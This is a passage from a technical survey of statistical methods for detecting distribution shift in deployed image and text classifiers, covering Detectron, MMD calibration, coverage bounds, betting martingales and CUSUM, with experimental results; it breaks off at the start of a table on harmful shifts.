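Dong and colleagues suggest that averaging over positions implicitly enlarges the batch, because each position responds to a different patch of the image. In the first layers, a CIFAR image may have 32 × 32 positions, so four images provide 4,096 activations per channel. These are far from independent. If any two positions in the same image have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,024 positions are worth

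1,024/(1 + 1,023 × 0.1) ≈ 9.9

independent ones. Even a million positions would be worth only 10, since the patches share the image's lighting, subject and camera. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.

Averaging over positions makes each image's feature less noisy, which raises δ, the size of the shift in standard deviations, but it does not raise n. If one clinic's photographs are darker than another's, every patch in a photograph repeats the same information about brightness, so more photographs are needed to tell whether dark ones have become more common. A permutation test must therefore reshuffle whole images. Treating the 4,096 activations as separate inputs would cause many false alarms, as happens with tests on the pixels of a single traffic sign.

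The benefit of averaging also depends on where in the image the change occurs. Noise across the whole image affects every position, so averaging preserves the change while reducing chance variation. A speck of dirt on the lens may affect only 10 of 1,024 positions, and averaging then shrinks the difference in activations to about a hundredth of its size.

### Training on the whole batch

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, also start from the deployed classifier but adapt it to each batch. Their method, Detectron, does not split the batch but uses every input for both training and testing. It trains copies of the classifier to contradict the original on the batch while remaining accurate on the training data. This should be easier when the batch is shifted, because the training data then do less to determine the answers.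 The procedure is as follows:

1. Copy the deployed classifier and continue training it on the labelled training data together with the batch. Reward the correct label on training inputs, and any class other than the original classifier's choice on batch inputs.
2. Stop when accuracy on separate validation data has dropped by more than five percentage points, or after a fixed number of passes through the data.
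3. Set aside the batch inputs on which the copy now disagrees with the original. Train a new copy to disagree on the rest, and continue with up to five copies.
4. Compute the disagreement rate, the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagreed.
5. Run the same procedure on 100 unshifted batches of the same size, drawn from reference inputs not used in training. Raise an alarm if the batch's disagreement rate is higher than the 95th percentile of theirs.

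For a batch input with N possible classes, the training loss is

−(1/(N − 1)) Σ log p_c,

where the sum runs over all classes except the one the original classifier chose, and p_c is the probability that the copy gives to class c. The loss is smallest when the copy spreads its probability evenly over the other classes. With two classes, this amounts to flipping the label. Each batch input has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so ten inputs together count for less than one training input. This makes agreement on the training data the first priority.

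A large neural network can learn to disagree on almost any ten images by memorising them, so disagreement alone is not evidence of a shift. The fifth step deals with this, because the copies can memorise unshifted batches just as easily. If training runs too long, the copies disagree on every input in both shifted and unshifted batches and the test has no power, so training must stop early. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the disagreement rate on unshifted batches is about one half.

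Calibrating the test can require training up to 500 copies of the classifier, but this uses only reference inputs, so an operator can complete it before deployment. Each new batch requires up to five more copies. The copies start from the trained classifier and need little further training. In one experiment with batches of 100 images, ten training steps were enough for an AUROC close to 100%. The operator also needs the labelled training data and access to the model's weights, which a hospital using a supplier's classifier may not have.

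A second version of Detectron averages the predictions of the original model and its copies, then computes the entropy of each average, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It uses a KS test to compare these entropies with those from unshifted batches, and also sets the threshold on the p-value by calibration.

### Detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 inputs

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts. The first was from CIFAR-10 to its later counterpart CIFAR-10.1, where their classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. The second used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes. Accuracy fell from 93% on images from three hospitals to 81% on images from another hospital with different equipment. The third used records of heart patients, with reference data from Cleveland and Hungary and deployed data from Switzerland and Long Beach, California.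 The AUROC of diagnoses made by a model built from decision trees fell from 0.88 to 0.70.

The table shows how often each test detected the shift in 100 batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, at an intended false alarm rate of 5%. An ensemble here is a set of classifiers trained separately from different random starting points. The Mahalanobis test measures how far the network's features lie from those of the training classes. H-divergence compares how well generative models fit the two samples separately and combined.

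| Test | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 20 / 50) | Camelyon17 (10 / 20 / 50) | Heart disease (10 / 20 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83% | 97 / 100 / 96% | 24 / 57 / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92% | 97 / 100 / 100% | 45 / 88 / 100% |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74% | 10 / 11 / 13% | 2 / 0 / 32% |
| Ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68% | 14 / 26 / 82% | 13 / 32 / 64% |
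| KS, classifier outputs | 7 / 5 / 12% | 16 / 38 / 87% | 13 / 22 / 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5 / 3 / 4% | 16 / 40 / 89% | 11 / 36 / 66% |
| Classifier test | 3 / 4 / 4% | 11 / 59 / 59% | 15 / 51 / 98% |
| MMD, learned kernel | 24 / 10 / 5% | 42 / 62 / 69% | 9 / 12 / 27% |
| H-divergence | 2 / 5 / 4% | 3 / 7 / 23% | 15 / 26 / 37% |

Detectron's advantage was largest on Camelyon17, where, with 10 images, it detected the shift 97% of the time and the next best test detected it 42% of the time. On CIFAR-10.1 with 10 images, it missed the shift in almost two thirds of batches. Its lead over a test based on the entropy of an ordinary ensemble was only two to four percentage points, with a standard error of about five points on each rate, so it may be due to chance, but the lead was clear with 50 images.

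These results follow the usual relation between batch size and power. A test on the mean of one feature that shifts by 0.4 standard deviations would detect the shift in 35%, 56% and 88% of batches of 10, 20 and 50 images. The entropy version of Detectron detected CIFAR-10.1 in 35%, 56% and 92% of batches of the same sizes. Detectron therefore finds a feature that responds more strongly to the shift, but it still needs about 40 images for 80% power.

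Detectron's detection rates on CIFAR-10.1 are also surprisingly high compared with those of a test that counts the classifier's errors using the correct label of every image. With error rates of 13% before the shift and 23% after it, that test would detect the change in about 20% of batches of 10 and 60% of batches of 50. Detectron achieved higher rates without labels for the batch. This is possible because the images can differ in ways that do not cause errors, but such a surprising result makes an independent replication especially valuable.

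The learned kernel's detection rate on CIFAR-10.1 fell from 24% to 5% as the batch grew. A sound test should not lose power with more data, so either the training was unstable or the threshold was inaccurate at the smallest batch size. The kernel's inventors tested it with far larger samples, and the comparison gives little evidence of how well it can work at those sizes.

### Calibrating on unshifted batches

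Detectron sets its threshold using only batches known to be unshifted, whereas an ordinary permutation test mixes the batch being tested with the reference data. Guille-Escuret and colleagues make the same change to the MMD test and call it clean calibration. Their test takes two separate sets of reference inputs, each as large as the batch, and computes the MMD between the first set and the batch. To find how large the MMD gets by chance, it reshuffles only the two reference sets, so out-of-distribution images in the batch cannot affect the threshold.

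The similarity measure uses features from contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, more similar features than versions of different images. The table shows the AUROC with and without clean calibration. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside the ImageNet classes, and the adversarial images are altered ImageNet photographs.

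| Shifted images and test | 3 images | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O, ordinary MMD | 64.3% | 72.4% | 86.9% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet-O, clean calibration | 65.3% | 73.2% | 88.0% | 97.7% |
| Plants, ordinary MMD | 88.3% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Plants, clean calibration | 95.4% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Adversarial, ordinary MMD | 35.2% | 53.8% | 86.6% | 98.8% |
| Adversarial, clean calibration | 70.5% | 84.0% | 96.6% | 99.5% |

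Clean calibration helped greatly with small batches of adversarial images but barely helped with ImageNet-O. Guille-Escuret and colleagues attribute the gain to removing the extra variation from reshuffling the batch together with the reference images. On CIFAR-10.1, with batches of 50 to 200, clean calibration did slightly worse than the ordinary permutation test.

The change also removes the guarantee on false alarms, because the ranking argument behind the permutation test requires the batch to be included in the reshuffling. If the reference images are unusually alike, every reshuffled distance is small and an ordinary batch looks shifted. With three images in each set, there are only ten different reshuffled distances, so an alarm at the 0.05 threshold requires the batch's distance to exceed all of them. When the test compares the means of one normally distributed feature, about 11%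 of unshifted batches raise an alarm instead of 5%.

An operator can avoid this by drawing many fresh pairs of sets from a large pool of reference data. The distance for an unshifted batch then comes from the same distribution as the distances between these pairs, so the ranking argument holds again. For the experiments in the table, Guille-Escuret and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs from the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. With that many pairs, the p-value can go as low as 1/5,001, even when the groups are tiny. The same approach would set a threshold for the channel averages of Dong and colleagues.

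With few calibration runs, the threshold is uncertain. If 100 unshifted batches determine a 5% threshold, as in Detectron, the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%. The standard errors of the detection rates do not include this uncertainty, because all 100 shifted batches were compared with the same threshold. The threshold for the heart disease records could also be too low, because only about 120 reference patients remained after training and validation. Two random batches of 50 from this group share about 21 patients on average, so they probably differ less from each other than batches of new patients would.

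Detectron's disagreement rate can take only 11 values on a batch of 10 inputs, so many batches tie with the threshold and do not cause an alarm. The actual false alarm rate may then be well below 5%, which could partly explain why the entropy version did so much better on the heart disease records.

The operator must also collect calibration batches the same way as deployment batches. If a deployment batch is a run of consecutive frames from a car's camera, calibrating on frames chosen at random from many drives would set the threshold too low. The operator should instead calibrate on short runs of consecutive frames from drives under reference conditions.

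### Coverage bounds and their real detection rates

Bar-Shalom and colleagues test for falls in the classifier's confidence without training or reshuffling. The coverage of a confidence threshold is the share of inputs whose confidence exceeds it, and they use ten thresholds with target coverages between 10% and 100%. For each threshold, they use the binomial distribution to calculate a lower bound that the true coverage on reference inputs should exceed with at least 99% probability. At deployment, they average the amounts by which the batch's coverage falls below these bounds.

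These bounds account for uncertainty in the reference data but not in the batch. With 49,000 reference images, they are almost equal to the target coverages. If 40% of reference images exceed a confidence threshold, the expected number in a batch of 10 is four, but three or fewer exceed it in 38% of unshifted batches. A violated bound is therefore weak evidence of a shift when the batch is small. Even without a shift, the average shortfall is above zero, because the test counts shortfalls but not surpluses. The t-test that Bar-Shalom and colleagues apply assumes this average is zero when there is no shift, so an operator with a small batch should use unshifted batches to set the test's threshold instead.

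The test needs only the ten thresholds and their bounds, so its speed does not depend on the amount of reference data. In a simulated comparison with a million reference inputs and a batch of 10, it took 0.0005 seconds, while KS tests on the classifier outputs took 95 seconds. Sorting the reference values once and storing them would remove much of this difference, because a KS test on 10 new inputs would then need only a few lookups per output.

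The AUROCs already reported for this method conceal a weakness at the smallest batch size. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also give the share of shifted batches that each test would miss at a threshold accepting at least 95% of unshifted ones. Subtracting that share from 100% gives a detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5% or less. These are the averages for the ResNet50 classifier:

| Test | AUROC, 10 images | Detected, 10 images | Detected, 20 | Detected, 50 |
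|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage bounds | 78% | 16% | 70% | 83% |
| KS, outputs | 61% | 33% | 36% | 73% |
| KS, embeddings | 72% | 44% | 52% | 63% |
| MMD, embeddings | 75% | 30% | 43% | 63% |

With 10 images, coverage bounds had the highest AUROC but the lowest detection rate in this table. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that raise false alarms too often for practical use. With 20 or 50 images, coverage bounds had the best detection rates too. Detection also depended on the classifier. With a small vision transformer, coverage bounds detected 44% of shifts from 10 images.

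These rates are rough because each comparison used only 15 random splits of the data. One sign is that the MMD on embeddings had an AUROC of 18% for a slight zoom with batches of 1,000. That is far worse than guessing, and nothing about the test explains it.

The averages also combine very different shifts. With 10 images from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, KS tests on embeddings reached an AUROC of 98% and all the other tests reached 100%. On ImageNet-O, coverage bounds reached only 61%, while the MMD on embeddings reached 96%. Coverage bounds use the classifier's confidence, which is a poor feature for detecting unfamiliar objects if the classifier is confident about them. They were the best test on a slight zoom that lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, with an AUROC of 70% compared with 57% for the next best test.

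### Comparing the methods

No single experiment covers all these tests, and the main results come from the researchers who proposed each one. The table lists what each test requires and how well it performed with its smallest informative batches. Detection rates and AUROCs are not directly comparable.

| Method | Additional information | How to set the threshold | Result | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
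| Channel averages, untrained score | Stored activation averages | Unshifted batches, but Dong and colleagues report only AUROC | AUROC 99.9%, 4 images | CIFAR-10 to house numbers |
| Channel averages, trained detector | Real or artificial shifted examples | Unshifted images | AUROC 95.4% or 90.1%, 1 image | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 |
| Detectron | Labelled training data and model weights | 100 unshifted batches | 35–37% detected, 10 images | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 |
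| Coverage bounds | Classifier's confidence | Unshifted batches, in place of the t-test | 16% detected, 10 images | Average over several changes to ImageNet |
| MMD with clean calibration | Network trained without labels | Fresh pairs of reference sets | AUROC 88.0%, 10 images | ImageNet to ImageNet-O |

Three groups tested their methods on CIFAR-10.1 at a 5% false alarm rate, which allows a more direct comparison. The learned kernel of Liu and colleagues detected the shift 74% of the time from about 2,000 images, half of them used for training. Guille-Escuret and colleagues applied an ordinary permutation test to contrastive features and detected the shift 15% of the time from 50 images, 70% from 200 and 99.7% from 500. They did not have to train on the batch, but their network had been trained on ImageNet, an additional source of data. Detectron detected the shift 83% to 92% of the time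 from 50 images.

The last two sets of results are not fully comparable, because Guille-Escuret and colleagues used only as many reference images as there were in the batch, which roughly doubles the batch size needed. Even so, Detectron did much better with 50 images than their test did with 100, when it detected the shift 33% of the time. A likely reason is that Detectron uses labelled data to find differences that matter to one particular classifier, while contrastive features describe images in general. But features from an ordinary supervised classifier did worse than contrastive ones in the same MMD test, with a detection rate of 31% for 200 images. Training on labels therefore doesn't fully explain Detectron's advantage, and adapting the classifier to each batch probably matters too.

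All these experiments used batches in which every input had shifted. If only half had, a test on a fixed feature would need about four times as many inputs. Detectron might need a smaller increase, since its copies could disagree mainly on the shifted inputs, but Ginsberg and colleagues did not test mixed batches.

Detectron is worth trying on batches of 10 to 50 if the operator has the training data and enough computing power. Otherwise, a simpler option that also uses the whole batch is to compute the MMD on embeddings from an existing network and calibrate it on many unshifted batches. A detector trained on channel averages suits an operator who can name the likely faults, such as blur or bad exposure, and produce examples of them. For batches of four, the published evidence covers only shifts so large that scoring each image separately would detect most of them.

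## Repeated testing and false alarms over time

The false alarm rates given so far apply to a single batch, but monitoring a deployed model means testing many batches. If nothing changes and an operator runs a 5% test on 30 independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Daily testing would produce about 18 false alarms a year. If a hospital collects new labels after each alarm, as Kore and colleagues suggest, labeling costs add up, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

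The operator can apply the Bonferroni correction to batches as well as to features. For 30 tests, the threshold on the p-value becomes 0.05/30, or 0.0017, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The lower threshold reduces the test's power. A batch of 25 inputs detects a mean shift of 0.5 standard deviations 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, but only 33% of the time at 0.0017. Restoring the power to 80% takes 57 inputs per batch. For a year of daily tests, the power of a batch of 25 falls to 13%, and the required batch grows to 80. A permutation test would also need at least 7,299 reshuffles, because fewer cannot give a p-value as low as 0.05/365.

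This correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but a model may run for years with no planned end. One alternative is to give test number t a threshold of 0.05/(t(t + 1)). These thresholds never add up to more than 0.05, but they soon become strict. On day 365 the threshold is about 1 in 2.7 million, and a batch needs 134 inputs for the same power.

These calculations assume a very large reference set. With a small one, the tests are not independent, because they all share its sampling error. Suppose the mean of 100 reference inputs is, by chance, 0.2 standard deviations below the true mean. A 5% test for increases then raises a false alarm on 37% of batches of 100. The rate averaged over all possible reference sets is still 5%, but an operator usually has only one reference set.

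### Correlated inputs

Successive inputs often resemble each other. In the driving example described earlier, 120 video frames were equivalent to only about 6 independent inputs under the assumed correlation. If a test treats the frames as 120 independent inputs, its threshold is about a quarter of the correct value, and it raises a false alarm on about 35% of unshifted batches instead of 5%.

One remedy is to space the inputs out. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, did this for a camera that guides a simulated aircraft along a runway. They picked one image at random from the about 30 in each taxi run. They point out that images from the same run can be so similar that several unusual ones may be no better evidence of a shift than one. If every pair of images in a run has a correlation of 0.5, all 30 provide less information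 than two independent images, so discarding 29 of them loses little information. But the operator has to wait for a new run to get another input.

### Detection delay and batch size

The detection delay is the number of inputs, or the time, between the start of a shift and the alarm. The mean time between false alarms is the average number of inputs before a false alarm when there is no shift. Some papers call it the average run length or the expected runtime. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both the detection delay and the mean time between false alarms.

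To compare batch sizes fairly, we can hold the mean time between false alarms at 10,000 inputs. The false alarm rate per batch is then 0.1% for batches of 10 and 1% for batches of 100. The table shows the average delay in detecting a shift in the mean of one feature, assuming that the inputs are independent, the reference set is very large and the shift starts at the beginning of a batch.

| Batch size | False alarm rate per batch | Delay, shift of 0.2 | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 1 |
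|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,430 | 152 | 19 |
| 25 | 0.25% | 710 | 66 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 410 | 60 | 50 |
| 100 | 1% | 270 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 2% | 260 | 200 | 200 |
| 500 | 5% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The best batch size depends on the size of the shift, which the operator doesn't know. Larger batches detect shifts more reliably, but the operator must wait longer for each one to fill. A batch of 200 almost always detects a shift of 0.5, while about 14 batches of 10 miss the same shift before one raises the alarm. Batches of 10 have the shortest detection delay for a shift of 1 and the longest for a shift of 0.2.

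Judging each batch on its own also wastes evidence. Three batches in a row that narrowly miss the threshold are a strong sign of a shift, but none of them raises an alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes this batch-by-batch approach as a Shewhart chart, which is common in industrial quality control because it is simple.

### Testing by betting

A sequential test updates its evidence after every input and can raise an alarm at any point, so it needs no batch size. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis of no shift. If the hypothesis is true, each bet must neither gain nor lose money on average, so the gambler's wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. If the inputs depart from the reference data in the way the gambler has bet on, the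 wealth grows.

Luo and colleagues built their test around a guessing game:

1. Pair the new image with a random reference image that has played no part in training, and shuffle the two.
2. Let a neural network, trained to tell older images from recent ones, guess which of the pair is newer. Without a shift, any network is right half the time on average.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1.46 if the guess is right and by 0.54 if it is wrong. This amounts to staking 46% of the wealth on the network being right.
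4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 100. Otherwise, add the new image to the recent ones, retrain the network and continue.

After n guesses, S of them correct, the wealth is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ.

Raising an alarm when wealth reaches 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. Suppose many gamblers play this game without a shift, each stopping at 100. The bets are fair, so their average wealth stays at 1. Nobody's wealth can be negative, so if more than 1% of them reached 100, the average would exceed 1. In general, an alarm at 1/α limits the chance to α however long the monitoring continues, a result known as Ville's inequality. This guarantee requires that, without a shift, each guess is equally likely to be right or wrong given all the earlier ones. Reusing a few reference images would break this condition, because an image that looks old by chance would let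 the network guess right repeatedly.

The stake determines which shifts the test can detect. With a stake of 46%, the wealth takes at least 13 guesses to reach 100, even if all of them are right. If the network is right with probability q, the logarithm of the wealth changes by q − 0.62 per guess on average, so the wealth tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. A network that is right 60% of the time has found a real difference, but a gambler betting on it at this stake would probably lose money. A gambler who knew the accuracy would stake 20% and typically reach 100 after about 230 guesses. Many newer methods adjust the stake as results come in.

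### Shifts that start late

A gambler with a fixed stake also loses money while there is no shift. When half the guesses are right, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.12 per guess. After 100 unshifted taxi runs, a typical gambler has six millionths of a unit left and needs 44 correct guesses in a row to reach 100 units, compared with 13 at the start. After 1,000 runs, the gambler needs about 330.

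Learning the stake reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) found that the median delay of an earlier betting method that learns the stake was about nine times as long when 4,000 unshifted inputs preceded the shift. They propose dividing the initial unit among many gamblers who start betting at different times. The gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing, but has only a small share of the money and must multiply it by more to bring the total to 1/α.

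A gambler who starts after t inputs receives a share slightly smaller than 1/t, so the logarithm of the wealth must rise by a little more than ln t extra to raise an alarm. For a false alarm limit of 1% and a shift after 10,000 inputs, the total rise needed is about 14 instead of 4.6. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that the delay of any method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must grow at least as fast as ln t. When the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 inputs, their method detected it two to five times as fast as earlier betting methods, both on synthetic data and on altered ImageNet photographs.

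### Detectors with a set time between false alarms

An operator who runs a monitor for years may accept an occasional false alarm in exchange for faster detection. Each new gambler can then start with a full unit instead of a share. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a detector of this kind, called an e-detector. The total wealth follows

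M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × b_t,

where b_t is the factor by which the bet on input t multiplies the money staked in the game. After t inputs, the gamblers have put in t units between them, and without a shift their total wealth averages t. If the alarm level is 1/α, the first false alarm therefore comes after at least 1/α inputs on average.

An e-detector starts a new bet with a full stake at every input, so it takes no longer to detect a late shift than an early one. But it will eventually raise a false alarm. If the mean time between false alarms is 5,000 inputs and the risk is constant, the chance of a false alarm is 18% within the first 1,000 inputs and 63% within the first 5,000. The stricter guarantee, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, suits an operator for whom one false alarm is very costly, such as an airline that would ground its fleet.

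The classic detector of this type is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that may rise by δ, it keeps a score

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + δx_t − δ²/2)

and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. Without a shift the score tends to fall, but it cannot drop below zero, so no losses build up before a late shift. *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (2024) gives e^h as a lower bound on the mean time to a false alarm. Raising h by 2.3 multiplies this bound by ten and adds only about 18 inputs to the delay for a shift of 0.5. If the mean time between false alarms is 10,000 inputs, as in the table above, a standard approximation gives delays of about 220, 49 and 15 inputs for shifts of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. These are shorter than the delays for any batch size in the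 table, but CUSUM achieves them only if the operator sets δ to the right value in advance.

Several detectors replace the single feature with the MMD, so the operator doesn't need to know how the distribution will change. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) compares incoming inputs with stored reference inputs and adds up the results, as CUSUM does. *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) applies the idea to inputs whose correlation fades with time. It computes the MMD between each block of inputs and the reference data, subtracts a constant to allow for chance differences, and adds up the remainders.

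*Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) computes the MMD on a sliding window of the latest W inputs. Successive windows share all but one input, so if one window raises no alarm, the next probably won't either. A threshold that gives the first window a false alarm rate of α therefore gives later windows a lower, unknown rate. According to *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023), ignoring this correlation can make the mean time between false alarms orders of magnitude longer than the stated minimum. The threshold is then higher than the operator wanted, so real shifts take longer to detect.

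To correct for the overlap, Cobb and colleagues simulate many unshifted streams from the reference data. At each step, they keep only the simulated streams that have not yet raised an alarm, and set the threshold so that a share α of these exceed it. The threshold changes over the first W windows and then stays constant. They tested windows of 25 with target mean times between false alarms of 128 to 1,024 inputs. The actual mean time was within about 1% of the target. Two earlier methods were typically off by 15% to 25%. The correction did not reduce the power of the MMD.

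They also tested the detector on Camelyon17, the microscope images described earlier, with 20,000 reference scans and a window of 100. The mean time between false alarms was 4,949 scans, close to the target of 5,000. After a switch to the new hospital, the detector took an average of 52.8 scans to raise an alarm, at which point only about half of the window came from that hospital. Filling a separate batch of 100 would have taken nearly twice as long.

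### Experiments on robots and aircraft

Luo and colleagues tested the guessing game on simulated taxi runs in which day gradually turned to night. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used the same game to identify the cause of a shift. Both studies compared the game with a conformal martingale, which ranks each new image by its distance from earlier ones and bets that the ranks will not be evenly spread. All the tests raised an alarm at a wealth of 100. The table gives the average delay, counting one image per run.

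| Shift | Guessing game | Conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, day to night (Luo and colleagues) | 14.5 | 161.2 |
| Aircraft, noisy camera (Hindy and colleagues) | 14.9 | 38.1 |
| Aircraft, new airport (Hindy and colleagues) | 21.7 | 62.8 |
| Floating robot, noisy camera (Hindy and colleagues) | 23.5 | 31.9 |
| Floating robot, new starting position (Hindy and colleagues) | 18.2 | 58.3 |

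The largest difference, for the change from day to night, depends heavily on the choice of features. When Luo and colleagues ran the conformal martingale on features from a trained network, its delay fell from 161.2 to 37.4 runs. It then missed the shift in 1 of 100 trials, compared with 34 before, while the guessing game missed it in none.

Two of the delays are close to 13, the minimum the stake allows. The network must have been right almost every time, so a larger stake might have raised the alarm sooner. The fixed stake also had an advantage in the aircraft simulations, because the shift began as soon as monitoring did. The same test would have been much slower to detect a shift that began after hundreds of normal flights.

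In 300 trials without a shift, the guessing game of Luo and colleagues raised two false alarms, after 44 and 57 runs. Hindy and colleagues had none in 100 aircraft trials of up to 200 images each. Both results are consistent with a 1% limit on the false alarm rate, although 100 trials without an alarm are too few to rule out a rate of 3%.

Luo and colleagues also experimented with a real robot that floats on a granite table and docks at a printed target. They covered the target with one more white strip after every run, until the robot failed at run 30. The test raised an alarm at run 21, while neither conformal martingale raised one before the failure. This single sequence shows that an early warning is possible, but not how often to expect one.

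To find the cause of a shift, Hindy and colleagues ran one monitor on the camera images and another on the system's outputs, which estimate the aircraft's position relative to the centre line. They treated an alarm from the image monitor as a sign of a faulty camera and an alarm from the output monitor as a sign of a new environment. Camera noise raised the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the sensor then reduced it to 0.175, while general retraining reduced it only to 0.549. The diagnosis depends on which monitor raises an alarm first, because many shifts eventually trigger both. In a later experiment, a third monitor, which tracked brightness, was the first to respond to a brightness change in 89% of trials.

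Each additional monitor also adds a risk of a false alarm, so two monitors with a limit of 1% each have a joint limit of 2%. The operator could keep the joint limit at 1% by averaging the wealth of the two and raising an alarm when the average reaches 100, because an average of martingales is also a martingale. The individual wealths would still give some indication of which monitor had detected the shift.

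### Learning what to bet on

For text and images, it is hard to name the feature to monitor in advance. Zhou and colleagues therefore learn a new witness function before each bet, using only earlier inputs from the stream. They estimate when a change most likely happened and train a classifier to tell the inputs before that point from those after it. The factor for the next bet is

b_t = 1 + 0.5 × (f_t(X_t) − average of f_t over the reference inputs),

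where f_t is the classifier's score. Training never uses the reference inputs, so their average is a fair estimate of what the score would be without a shift. It is not exact, however, and the guarantee holds only in the limit of a large reference set.

In one version, the classifier works on embeddings, and in another, on the answers to yes/no questions that a language model proposes after comparing earlier inputs. The researchers tested both on restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%, and on bird photographs in which the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% or the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. A fourth stream was clinical notes that an AI system drafted before and after an update.

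At the same intended time between false alarms, the learned detectors generally raised the alarm sooner than detectors with a fixed measure, although the paper gives the delays only as curves. Questions worked best for the reviews, where only one thing had changed, while embeddings did better on the clinical notes, where the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts. A fixed detector aimed at the correct change was slow on the reviews because the sentences the researchers wrote to describe the change did not closely match how it appeared in the embeddings.

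The reference set contained only 30 inputs, which was enough in simulations without a shift to keep the mean time between false alarms above the target in nearly every setting. It fell below the target with 10 reference inputs and a target of 10,000. Results on unshifted reviews and photographs were also consistent with the targets. Zhou and colleagues did not run the language-model version on unshifted streams, because of the cost, but they argue that its false alarms are also under control, since the questions depend only on past inputs.

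All three artificial shifts were large. An operator who knew in advance to count mentions of the atmosphere would see a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations in the reviews, for which the formula n ≈ 6.2/δ² gives a batch size of about 12.

### Small shifts and small reference sets

A small shift still takes many inputs to detect when evidence is added up input by input. In the guessing game, a network that is right 55% of the time needs about 920 guesses even with the best stake, compared with 230 for one that is right 60% of the time. Halving the network's advantage over chance quadruples the delay, just as halving δ quadruples the batch size needed. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) proves a similar bound for its betting test. The delay grows in proportion to 1/Δ², apart from a logarithmic factor, where Δ is the change in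 the average of the chosen feature.

Their test also addresses a weakness of ordinary conformal martingales, which add every new input to the reference data. After a shift, the shifted inputs gradually become part of the reference data, and later ones no longer look unusual. A fixed reference set avoids this, but repeated comparisons with the same inputs are not independent. Kuang and Xia calculate the correct odds. With n reference values, input number t has n + 1 possible ranks, and without a shift the probability of rank j is

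(1 + N_j)/(n + t),

where N_j is the number of earlier inputs with that rank. A rank that has come up often is more likely to come up again, because the gap between the neighbouring reference values is probably wide. Bets that are fair at these odds limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even with a small reference set.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with strong artificial damage, such as noise or blur, using the entropy of a classifier's outputs as the feature. With 20 reference images, the test detected 80% of the shifts within 28 images, while an ordinary conformal martingale needed 176. With 50 reference images, the test needed 20 images and the martingale needed 40. As in the aircraft simulations, the damage was present from the first image.

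However, a small reference set limits the power of any such test, no matter how long the operator keeps monitoring. An endless stream would reveal the shifted distribution completely, but the operator would still know the original one only from n reference inputs. If the mean of a normal feature moves by δ standard deviations, Kuang and Xia show that a test whose 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm holds for every distribution can detect the shift with a probability of at most

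Φ(δ√n − 1.645).

This is also the power of a test that compares a single batch of n inputs with a very large reference set. For a shift of 0.5, the detection rate is at most 80% with 25 reference inputs and at most 47% with 10.

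## Whether a detected shift harms the model

A shift is harmful if it lowers the model's performance by more than a tolerance the operator has chosen, such as five percentage points of accuracy. A two-sample test doesn't take this tolerance into account. It tests for any difference between the batch and the reference data, and smaller differences become detectable as the batch grows. The formula n ≈ 6.2/δ² gives a batch size of about 100 inputs for detecting a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, and about 10,000 for a shift of 0.025. After the smaller shift, 51% of inputs lie above the reference median instead of 50%. An alarm would be correct but would rarely justify retraining the model.

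A large hospital would therefore get more of these alarms than a small clinic using the same model, because it collects more inputs. The operator could set a minimum distance for raising an alarm, but would then need to know which distances indicate a harmful shift.

### Distance and lost performance

Two shifts of the same distance can change a model's performance very differently. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated two classes of points, each normally distributed around its own centre with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is optimal for the original class proportions, and only those proportions change. Their set-up gives the following exact values, with the KS distance measured along the line through the two centres.

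| Distance between centres | Share of class 1 | KS distance | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
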